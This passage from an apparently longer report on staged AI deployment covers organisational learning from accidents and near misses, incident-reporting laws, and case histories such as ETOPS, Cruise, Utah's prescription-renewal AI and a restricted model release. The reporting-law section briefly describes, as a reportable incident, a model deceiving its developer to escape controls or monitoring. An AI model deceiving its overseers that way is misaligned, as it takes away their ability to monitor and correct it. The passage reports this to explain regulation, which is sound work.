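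Ten minutes isn't long, but the experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it doesn't show how often people would need to repeat the intervention. In the Polish study, doctors' unaided detection apparently fell after AI arrived, even though nearly half of the colonoscopies in that period (648 of 1,382) were done without it. Periods of unaided work may restore people's attention to a machine without fully preserving the skill that the machine replaces. Or the doctors may have lost no skill and just been busier.

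A benefits office could give each reviewer a few claims a week with the AI's answer hidden until the reviewer has reached a decision. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its answer before forming their own, so hiding the answer first should also guard against what happened to the nurses. Reviewers would keep using the benefit rules, and the office would learn how often they disagree with the AI. If the office began these checks before introducing the AI system, it could also see whether reviewers' unaided accuracy was falling, which few organisations that use AI would otherwise notice.

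Varying the machine's reliability worked well in the simulator but is harder to copy, because no department could responsibly make its AI system worse on alternate weeks. It could instead vary the number of planted errors, with 30 one week and none the next, so that reviewers never settle on a fixed idea of how often the system fails. But Parasuraman and colleagues varied the computer's real performance, and did so every ten minutes, so an office that tried this would have to check whether varying the planted errors has the same effect.

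## What organisations learn from minor incidents

Staged deployment assumes that organisations learn from small failures before they face large ones. For example, a department that has dealt with garbled meeting summaries for a year is expected to have better rules and routines as a result. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with AI. But airlines, railways and space launch providers have decades of accident records, and researchers have used them to check whether organisations that have had more failures have fewer afterwards.

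### Accidents with one cause and accidents with several

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) followed 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997, during which the airlines had 1,346 accidents and incidents. An accident killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft, while an incident was a less serious event that affected safety or could have.

Some of these events had a single cause. In 1995, turbulence seriously injured a Delta flight attendant who hadn't sat down, although the pilot had told everyone to. Others had several causes. In a Southwest accident in 1997, an engine sucked in birds and the pilot wrongly abandoned the take-off. A flight attendant then ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, talking to the other attendants or finding out where the suspected fire was. Southwest had also failed to train its crews to work together.

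Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied they were:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with only one kind of cause scores 0, and one with four kinds in equal shares scores 1.39. They calculated this score for each event and for all of an airline's events together. They used events from the previous three years and gave older ones less weight.

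Airlines averaged about four accidents or incidents per 100,000 departures, and each recent event predicted about 0.04 fewer. The variety of causes made more difference. Airlines whose individual events had causes one standard deviation more varied went on to have 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across all of an airline's events predicted 1.66 fewer.

Haunschild and Sullivan think airlines investigate accidents more thoroughly when they can't simply blame the pilot. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace engine covers, and the engines lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline examined its underlying problems and found that pressure to leave on time had contributed to both.

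Airlines learned much less from simple accidents. After accidents with a single cause, they had fewer accidents of that kind, but no fewer with several causes. This is a problem for the competence claim, because many errors in low-stakes uses of AI are simple. If an AI system keeps attributing remarks to the wrong colleague, a department can give it a list of attendees. The department learns little from this about how an outdated income threshold, a hurried reviewer and a missing alert might together stop a family's benefits.

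Variety also mainly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The largest carriers didn't measurably benefit from the variety of their own accidents, but improved as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that people in one part of a complex organisation often don't know what happens in another. A department where one team handles meeting summaries and another handles benefits could have the same problem.

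Haunschild and Sullivan analysed airline accidents and incidents separately and found that airlines with varied accidents later had fewer accidents, and those with varied incidents later had fewer incidents. They didn't report whether experience with incidents alone led to fewer accidents. Staged deployment relies on that kind of learning, from minor failures to serious ones.

### Rocket launches and railways

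*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared what organisations learn from success and from failure, using records of more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that hadn't, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Success brought no similar gain, and organisations were poor at learning from small failures and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm and by luck did not). A successful low-stakes pilot will consist mostly of successes, small failures and near misses.

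The airline records don't clearly show that airlines learn more from worse failures. Airlines whose recent events had been more severe generally went on to have more events, perhaps because badly run airlines have both more accidents and worse ones. But among airlines with few types of aircraft, those with more severe recent events went on to have fewer events.

Railways seem to learn from different sources depending on how well they are doing. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railway's accident rate with its aspiration level, roughly the rate its managers would consider acceptable. Railways near that level benefited more from their own experience, while those further from it benefited more from the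 experience of other railways. If departments learn in the same way, one whose pilot goes much better than expected might learn more from other departments' failures than from its own record.

### Whether these organisations really learned

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on this line of research and names all three studies as examples. Researchers often use an organisation's counts of past successes and failures to predict whether it will fail. That method can find learning where there is none. After each failure, the count of successes rises while the count of failures stays the same, until the next failure occurs. A regression will therefore link a higher count of successes to failure, and a higher count of failures to success. When the method was applied to 1,000 sets of random outcomes, it produced a statistically significant effect in most of them.

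The same paper tried the method on American liver transplants. The results seemed to show that transplant centres learned from patients' deaths, but the apparent benefit was only half as large as the one the method produced from random data. In a simpler test on more than 111,000 transplants, patients did slightly worse if the centre's previous patient had died within a day. Their own risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 1.1%. Deaths further back, up to ten transplants earlier, made no difference.

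This criticism applies most directly to the rocket study, which counted both successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the past three years' events, which is closer to what the critique recommends, and their main finding concerns the variety of causes. But airlines with more accidents also had more varied causes (the correlation was 0.82), so it is hard to separate the effect of variety from the effect of number. The transplant test covers only improvement within ten operations, so it could miss a centre that took a year to change its procedures.

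It is therefore unclear how much organisations learn even from serious failures. There is even less reason to think they learn from trivial ones, because people often don't recognise them as failures.

### Near misses that reassure people

Suppose an AI summarises a meeting and reports that the attendees approved a batch of payments they had postponed. A finance officer who was at the meeting happens to read the summary and stops the payments. One manager might conclude that the department's checks work, while another might notice that the error was caught by chance, because nobody had asked the officer to read the summary.

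Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they didn't necessarily think a failure had become less likely. A department head could therefore know an AI system's error rate and still become more willing to take risks with it after a near miss. The decisions were hypothetical, so the experiments don't show how strong the effect is when people are responsible for the result.

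How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but became more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, the first interpretation is much more common, and safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

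### The foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam. NASA's original design requirements didn't allow the tank to shed foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that it had done so on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. The shuttles returned anyway, and engineers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

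During a 2002 launch of the shuttle Atlantis, a piece of foam broke off and damaged one of the booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the incident, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

On January 16, 2003, 81 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a 1.7-pound piece of foam hit the front edge of its left wing (Times Higher Education, *Reaching for the stars is the ultimate challenge*, 2005). Cameras recorded the strike, and worried engineers asked for detailed satellite pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that managers refused. They had decided, without adequate data, that the strike was a "turnaround" issue, meaning that technicians could repair the tiles after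 landing. Columbia broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

Within months of the Columbia disaster, investigators had gone through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have begun much of that work after the earlier Atlantis launch, when foam also broke off but happened to hit a less vulnerable place.

NASA's long run of safe landings was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed. Even if each foam loss had a 1 in 50 chance of being fatal, the shuttle would have had about a 30% chance of getting through 60 of them unharmed (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). The shuttle's managers had years of experience with foam loss, and had wrongly concluded from it that foam was not a serious danger.

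Every shuttle launch was high-stakes, so NASA had far more reason to investigate small signs of trouble than a department has to investigate a bad meeting summary.

### How quickly organisations forget

Even when organisations learn, they may not remember for long. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, launch organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, they would still have 70% of the lessons from failures after three years (0.89³) and 4% of those from successes (0.34³).

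Madsen and Desai inferred these percentages from how quickly past launches stopped predicting later results, not from tests of what people remembered, and their model is one of those questioned in the critique. The gap may therefore be smaller than it looks. The airline study also suggests forgetting, since its model fitted better with only the past three years of data than with each airline's whole record since 1983.

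NASA's history suggests that organisations can forget even a disaster. The agency lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia 17 years later. The technical causes were different, but Francisco Polidoro, David Chandler and Pamela Haunschild used the two accidents to study why organisations repeat serious mistakes, according to The Daily Texan's *Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016).

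An organisation can lose what it has learned through staff turnover. If a quarter of a department's reviewers leave each year, only 56% of those who saw an incident will still be there two years later. Managers can make this worse by firing whoever made the mistake. Desai warned that some managers fire people after a failure, or even replace the whole workforce, when they should be learning from it. According to Haunschild and Sullivan, the organisation assumes that the problem has gone once the person at fault has left.

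A written record can remain useful after the people involved have left, but only if it explains the cause. A new reviewer would learn nothing from "Summary corrected." A better entry would be "The system reported a postponed payment as approved, and we caught it only because someone from finance happened to read the summary." The reviewer would then know what to look for and that the department had no reliable check.

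### What makes an incident useful

Organisations can't learn from incidents that nobody reports. Executives told the management researcher Amy Edmondson that only 2% to 5% of failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy, but that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes her conclusion that many failures go unreported as a result. It also cites work on nursing by Anita Tucker and Edmondson, which found that hospitals weren't learning from the problems their staff met every day. Organisations evidently don't learn much from small errors just because they happen often.

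The number of reported incidents also depends on how reports are collected. When the FAA introduced computerised surveillance in 1984, reported airline incidents rose substantially. A department that improves its reporting during an AI trial will probably see a similar rise, which wouldn't necessarily mean that the AI system had got worse.

Somebody then has to investigate, even if nobody was hurt. Airlines probably do this better than anyone, but Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* that, while airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, they learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that near misses which seem benign "might be slipping through the cracks". Most errors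 in low-stakes uses of AI will also seem benign, so organisations could miss them in the same way.

Leaders can change how their staff see near misses. Madsen and colleagues examined problems on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. According to Design World, NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. That may be hard to copy in a low-stakes pilot, because staff are unlikely to believe a manager who says that meeting summaries are vitally important. The manager could more honestly say that the summaries matter little, but that the department will soon use similar AI for benefits and wants to know how it fails.

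Organisations can also learn from incidents elsewhere. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* describes four ways railways learn from accidents. They can analyse their own, copy how other railways responded, adopt outside investigators' recommendations after a particular accident, or follow new regulations based on patterns across the industry. The last two depend on an outside body finding out what happened. Even then, an organisation may not act. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but Air France hadn't made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

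### Which AI incidents companies must report

An outside body could collect AI incidents in the same way, but the main laws cover only serious ones. The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
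- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, but not ordinary tools for summarising meetings. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them, so providers need to check when this duty applies to them.

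California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers only developers of the most powerful models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control over a model that injures somebody. The fourth, which can be a near miss, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

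Here is how the two laws would probably treat some invented incidents:

| Incident | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| An AI summary attributes a remark to the wrong colleague | No report | No report |
| An AI summary nearly triggers a wrong payment, but someone happens to notice | No report | No report |
| An AI system drafts a wrongful benefit refusal, and a reviewer stops it | No report | No report |
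| An AI system illegally refuses benefits to people because of their ethnicity | Report | No report |
| A powerful model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Report only if it leads to one of the listed harms | Report if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

Staged deployment is supposed to let people learn from incidents like the first three, but neither law requires anyone to report them. This is reasonable, since regulators couldn't read a report about every misattributed remark. The EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, so the wrongful refusal may leave some trace. But a log records what the system did, and it usually won't show that a reviewer caught the error only by luck.

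Organisations therefore have to keep their own records of minor incidents. The Australian Government's guidance puts incident investigation in its second stage, and by then a department may have forgotten most of what went wrong in the first. The department would do better to start on the first day, using a short form to record what the AI system got wrong, who noticed, whether noticing it was part of their job, and what would have happened if they had been away. Every few months, someone from the benefits team could read the forms together and look for shared causes, as the airline did with its de-icing and engine covers.

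## Programmes that raised the stakes step by step

Some organisations have already raised the stakes in planned steps and left records of how they did it. Twin-engine airliners, driverless cars, an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah and one of Anthropic's most capable AI models all began under tight limits. Regulators or the companies later loosened the limits on all but the prescription system, and Utah plans to loosen those too. For each case, the questions are what the steps were, what somebody had to show before taking them, who decided, and what happened next.

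### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

When an engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the pilots have to reach an airport on the remaining engine. That may take 20 minutes over France and three hours over the Pacific. The aircraft, crew and procedure are much the same, so flying further from airports raises the stakes but barely changes the task. Few programmes isolate stakes so well, but the stakes were never low, because the airliners carried passengers from the start.

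From 1953, an American rule required these aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, calculated at their speed on one engine. The FAA later extended the limit in steps under a programme called ETOPS (extended operations). The table combines the history given in an FAA rule (2007) with the engine standards in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*.

| Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | First allowed | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience with that aircraft and engine |
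|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | 0.05 | None |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 12 months |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months of 120-minute operations |
| More than 180 minutes | 2000, at first only 207 minutes in the North Pacific | 0.01 | Existing approval for 180 minutes |

The FAA approves the aircraft and the airline separately. Before approving an aircraft with a particular engine, the FAA normally expects the world's airlines to have run that combination for at least 250,000 engine-hours. The 180-minute standard allows about five engine shutdowns over that many hours. The manufacturer must also look for the cause of each shutdown and list the fixes that airlines have to make. The airline must then show that it can maintain the aircraft and train its staff, and complete at least one validation flight. An airline therefore can't qualify on the aircraft's record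 alone. Similarly, an AI system's good accuracy record isn't evidence that a particular team can supervise it.

The FAA tightened the engine standard faster than it lengthened the flights. Once one engine has failed, the chance that the other fails before landing is roughly the shutdown rate multiplied by the time to the airport:

120 minutes: 0.05 ÷ 1,000 × 2 hours = 1 in 10,000

180 minutes: 0.02 ÷ 1,000 × 3 hours ≈ 1 in 17,000

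By this measure the longer flights should have been safer, provided that engines fail independently of each other. The FAA also required more equipment and checks than for ordinary flights. Aircraft need at least three independent sources of electricity, and their cargo fire suppression must last 15 minutes longer than the longest permitted flight to an airport. Mechanics do an extra check before departure.

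Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell to less than half those of the 1980s. Boeing (2011) counted more than seven million ETOPS flights by its own twin-engine jets. The FAA attributes much of the improvement in engine reliability to the ETOPS requirements. But engines on larger aircraft improved too, so part of the gain might have come without the programme.

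The shutdown standard didn't cover every cause of losing both engines, such as running out of fuel. In August 2001, a twin-engine airliner landed without power in the eastern Atlantic because its crew hadn't noticed a fuel leak. Another had landed without power in North America in 1983, after ground staff loaded too little fuel. The FAA called both landings extremely lucky, and its 2007 rule required new designs to warn pilots while they still have enough fuel to reach another airport. If a department moves on to benefit decisions because its reviewers catch nearly every wrong date, its standard could also leave out some causes of failure.

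### Whether tests replaced experience for the Boeing 777

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly its new 777 up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as they received it, instead of after about two years. In the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), the agency agreed to accept five things in place of the usual service experience:

- engines designed to avoid shutdowns, where earlier rules had only required that a shutdown be safe
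- a design that removed the causes of shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft
- tests that included 3,000 simulated flights for the engine and 1,000 flights for a complete aircraft
- failures in those tests no more frequent or serious than on aircraft with 180-minute approval
- a system for tracking and fixing every problem that could affect safety on long flights.

The FAA considered none of these sufficient alone. It chose 3,000 simulated flights because 99% of the problems that had shut down engines on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared within that many flights.

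Two organisations that commented on the plan wanted some real service first. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for engines derived from older designs, or 50,000 for new ones. The other objected that no all-new aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough from the first day, and that a test programme is too short to show that an engine meets the standard.

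In discussing reliability from the first day, the FAA cited the Airbus A320. Four months after the aircraft entered service, its enghines' shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 hours, seven times the 180-minute limit, and it took another year to fall below that limit. But there were only two shutdowns in the first two years, and the early rate looked high because the fleet had flown so little when the first one happened. The FAA concluded that the engine had been reliable all along, although two shutdowns are rather few to prove that.

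The FAA conceded that no feasible test programme could measure such a low failure rate with confidence, so it set no numerical shutdown rate for the tests. A board of its own specialists examined the cause of each failure and whether the fix worked.

The 777 entered service in 1995. United, the first airline to fly it, kept it within 120 minutes of an airport for the first few months to reassure its pilots, and European regulators insisted on the 20,000 or 50,000 engine-hours. In 2003 a 777 lost an engine over the Pacific, flew for 177 minutes on the other and landed safely in Hawaii. By 2011, the FAA allowed some 777s to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport.

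So testing seems to have replaced the usual wait for experience with the 777. But the tests relied on decades of experience with other airliners, since engineers designed many of them around faults that had already stopped engines in service. The FAA agreed with one critic that past experience loses its relevance once a new design differs enough from the old. AI developers have a much shorter list of past failures to work from, and a new model can differ from the previous one in ways that nobody planned.

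Airlines also found substitutes for direct experience. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) notes that most approvals after the early years went to airlines that hadn't completed the standard period of service with the aircraft and engine concerned. An airline might instead have years of experience with a related engine on another aircraft, or might practise ETOPS procedures on flights that didn't need them. Shutdown rates fell over those years, so the full period of service evidently wasn't essential when an airline had related experience and the FAA examined its procedures closely.

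Neither tests nor years of routine flights reveal every fault. In April 2018, the FAA cut the limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Rolls-Royce had warned that hours at high thrust might make an engine fail before the aircraft reached an airport. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) describes this as a risk after the other engine has already failed. One failure could therefore help cause the second, and the simple multiplication above would understate the danger. Routine flights were unlikely to expose this, because neither engine has to run at high thrust for hours while both are working.

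AI oversight could have the same kind of hidden weakness. If an AI system starts making many more errors on benefit decisions, its reviewers will suddenly have to reject far more files, and they may miss errors because they are overloaded. A year with few errors wouldn't show whether they could cope.

### Driverless cars at Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, first opened its driverless taxis to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, where streets are wide and it rarely rains, and later expanded to San Francisco. Its rival Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors (GM), began in San Francisco, at night and in quieter districts, then extended its hours and area. Both companies chose their own routes and pace within the limits of state permits. In August 2023, California regulators let both charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

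On October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Cruise said its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape, but in this crash it made the injury worse, much like negative transfer in people.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit. According to Luu's notes on the later investigation, the DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise's staff had meant to play the full video in meetings with officials, but a bad internet connection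 sometimes prevented this. No one from Cruise mentioned in any of those meetings that the car had dragged the woman.

The law firm blamed a "passive, nontransparent approach" and a basic misunderstanding of what regulators need to know. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both GM and Cruise, and that its report left out GM's internal discussions.

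Cruise stopped its driverless taxi service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). GM stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

Cruise had dealt with regulators for years by then, and had presumably reported many smaller problems to them. That practice didn't prepare its staff to tell officials plainly about a serious injury. This is direct but anecdotal evidence against the competence claim, since reporting is one of the organisational routines that might seem most likely to carry over. The crash also exposed a weakness in California's permits, because the agencies that decided where Cruise could drive depended heavily on the company to tell them how its cars behaved.

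Waymo's expansion has gone far better. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers more than 270 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo found 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. That is 841 fewer injury crashes, or about 185 instead of about 1,026.

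The company added roughly 50 million of those miles between April and June 2026, and the results got no worse. The previous analysis, which Waymo (2026) published in June, included Atlanta for the first time and found 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles. Waymo counted only 5.4 million of those miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would be expected to have one serious-injury crash over that distance, at their average rate for the five cities, so the overall figure is weak evidence about Atlanta.

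The comparison covers ordinary streets, not motorways. Quartz (2026) also reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Within those limits, the system has stayed safe as it moved to new cities.

That is evidence about the cars more than about the people who oversee them. It also doesn't show that starting in Phoenix made Waymo's cars safe in San Francisco, because Waymo compares them with human drivers, not with the cars of a similar company that started on harder streets. Cruise did start on harder streets, but its software, managers and attitude to disclosure were also different.

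### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic diseases. The state's AI office suspended some of the usual rules for a 12-month pilot. The system can issue renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It may not change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

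Utah's programme keeps the kind of decision the same at each step but changes how soon a doctor sees it. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review the decisions afterwards. In the final phase the system has more freedom, although pharmacists can still refer any renewal to a doctor.

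Reports of the first threshold differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also gives it as 250 patients, whereas Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Under the per-class rule, a pilot covering ten classes would need 2,500 checks instead of about 250, and reaching the threshold for blood pressure pills wouldn't reduce the checks required for antidepressants.

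After five months, the pilot was still in its first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review.

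If those rates hold throughout, the AI would recommend renewal for 180 of the first 250 patients, and doctors would disagree with about 16 of those recommendations before any drugs reached the patients. It would recommend renewal for 720 of the next 1,000, and doctors would disagree with about 65, but by then the patients might already be taking the pills. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, for instance if the doctor only wanted a recent blood test, so the 91% figure doesn't show whether the second phase would be safe. The state would need to know what the doctors objected to and what could have happened to the patients.

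Agreement between the doctors and the AI may also overstate how good the system is. The doctors saw the AI's recommendation before they decided, which makes agreement more likely, and they could miss a problem that isn't in the information they have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed part of this question in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health records.

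The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The AI office replied that doctors were still checking every recommendation, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reported. This reply addresses the worry about the first phase but not the later ones. Some of the clinicians responsible for licensing felt blindsided by the programme, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

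Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach to the FAA. The FAA required more safeguards as twin-engine airliners flew further from airports, while Doctronic's system will have fewer checks as it handles more patients. That may be reasonable if the first phases show that it rarely makes dangerous mistakes. But reviewing 250 renewals one by one gives doctors practice at a different task from spotting a worrying pattern among thousands that nobody checked first.

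### Releasing a powerful model to selected users first

Anthropic limited who could use its model Claude Mythos Preview, rather than which tasks they could start with. Because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme, which was meant to give defenders a head start on attackers. Partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the programme began with nearly 50 partners and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

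The stakes were high from the start, because these organisations run software that billions of people depend on. Anthropic relied on the organisations' existing skill. A bank's security team, for example, already knows how to test a flaw without bringing down the payment system. The approach resembles surgical programmes in which experienced surgeons try a new technique first, and it avoids the question of whether practice on trivial work prepares anyone for serious work.

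On June 9, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. The company itself decided to release it. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic and its partners may have learned a great deal in those two months about what the model could do and which flaws needed fixing. That period was less useful for learning how the public would misuse the model, since partners with a professional interest in security had little reason to trick it into helping with a crime. With the general release, Anthropic began relying on its safeguards instead of the care of chosen users. It would have needed to test those safeguards separately, with people who were trying to get around them.

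Some observers doubted the reasons for the restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the restriction to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a text generator whose successors the public soon welcomed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was real and about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If a new model turns out to be less dangerous than its developer feared, a general release without incident doesn't show that the restricted stage made it safe.

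### What case histories can show

None of these programmes has a comparison group that skipped the steps. The 777 comes closest, because it skipped the usual service, but it first had to pass extra tests that earlier aircraft hadn't faced. European regulators asked for more experience with the same aircraft than the FAA did, but this difference is a weak natural experiment. Crashes after a double engine failure are so rare that both policies would probably have led to the same clean record even if one was somewhat riskier.

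Successful programmes are also easier to find. ETOPS has lasted for four decades, and regulators and manufacturers like to talk about it. A government department that tried AI on meeting notes, moved on to benefits, had a bad month and quietly returned to paper would leave much less of a record. Cruise left a detailed one only because its failure injured somebody and led to a public investigation. An airline that couldn't meet the ETOPS requirements never flew the ETOPS routes, so it doesn't appear in the safety figures.

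Case histories are useful for showing that something can happen, but these two don't show how often it does. With the 777, a demanding regulator accepted tests in place of years of service, and no disaster followed. Cruise operated for years under permits and still handled its first serious injury badly.

These programmes also show what the steps involved, which advice to "start small" usually leaves out. ETOPS combined longer flights with better engines, more equipment, new maintenance rules and continued monitoring by the regulator. An organisation that copies only the gradual increase in stakes has no reason to expect the same results.

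### What to require before moving up

A benefits office could borrow several of these requirements before it lets an AI system draft decisions that affect claimants. It should set the standard in advance, as the FAA did, and assess the AI system and the reviewers separately. The system might have to keep serious errors below a fixed rate on a sample of closed claims, while the reviewers might have to catch a fixed share of planted errors. Strong results on one test shouldn't make up for weak results on the other. The office shouldn't use an excellent system that nobody can supervise, or rely on excellent reviewers to make up for a poor system, because they will eventually get tired.

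The office needs to examine the causes of errors as well as count them, because a count can mislead, as the FAA has explained. Under a limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day can have seven shutdowns in a year and stay within the limit. An airline with ten such aircraft flying the same hours exceeds it after one. The FAA therefore doesn't withdraw an airline's approval for a high rate alone, but it may do so if several shutdowns have a common cause that the airline hasn't fixed. Similarly, a small benefits team that misses one serious error may have been unlucky, but if it misses three because the screen hides the claimant's previous address, it isn't ready, even if its overall score is good.

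Before moving to the next level, the team should also rehearse the worst failure it might face there. During its tests, the 777 made long flights on one engine with no passengers on board. The office could simulate a morning when the AI system wrongly refuses a third of all claims. The team would then see whether anyone notices, how long it takes to stop the letters and whether the reviewers can clear the backlog by hand, none of which it can learn from a good year with meeting summaries.

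Whoever approves the step should get the evidence directly. Utah's first results came from doctors who worked for the company under review, and California's DMV relied on Cruise to describe its own crash. An internal auditor who picks files at random would be harder to mislead and less likely to want the pilot to succeed.

The office should decide beforehand what would make it reduce the AI system's role, and by how much. When Rolls-Royce reported the problem with the 787's engines, the FAA let airlines keep flying the aircraft on routes closer to airports instead of grounding it. This was possible because those routes and the crews who flew them still existed. If a benefits office dismisses its caseworkers as soon as the AI system moves up to higher-stakes decisions, it will have no one who knows how to make those decisions if it needs to return them to humans.

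## How supervision of AI changes with experience

The programmes for airliners, driverless cars and prescriptions kept good records of the steps, but few of what individual supervisors learned. The best data on such learning come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands. By default, its users must approve each action. They can turn this requirement off (full auto-approve), and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

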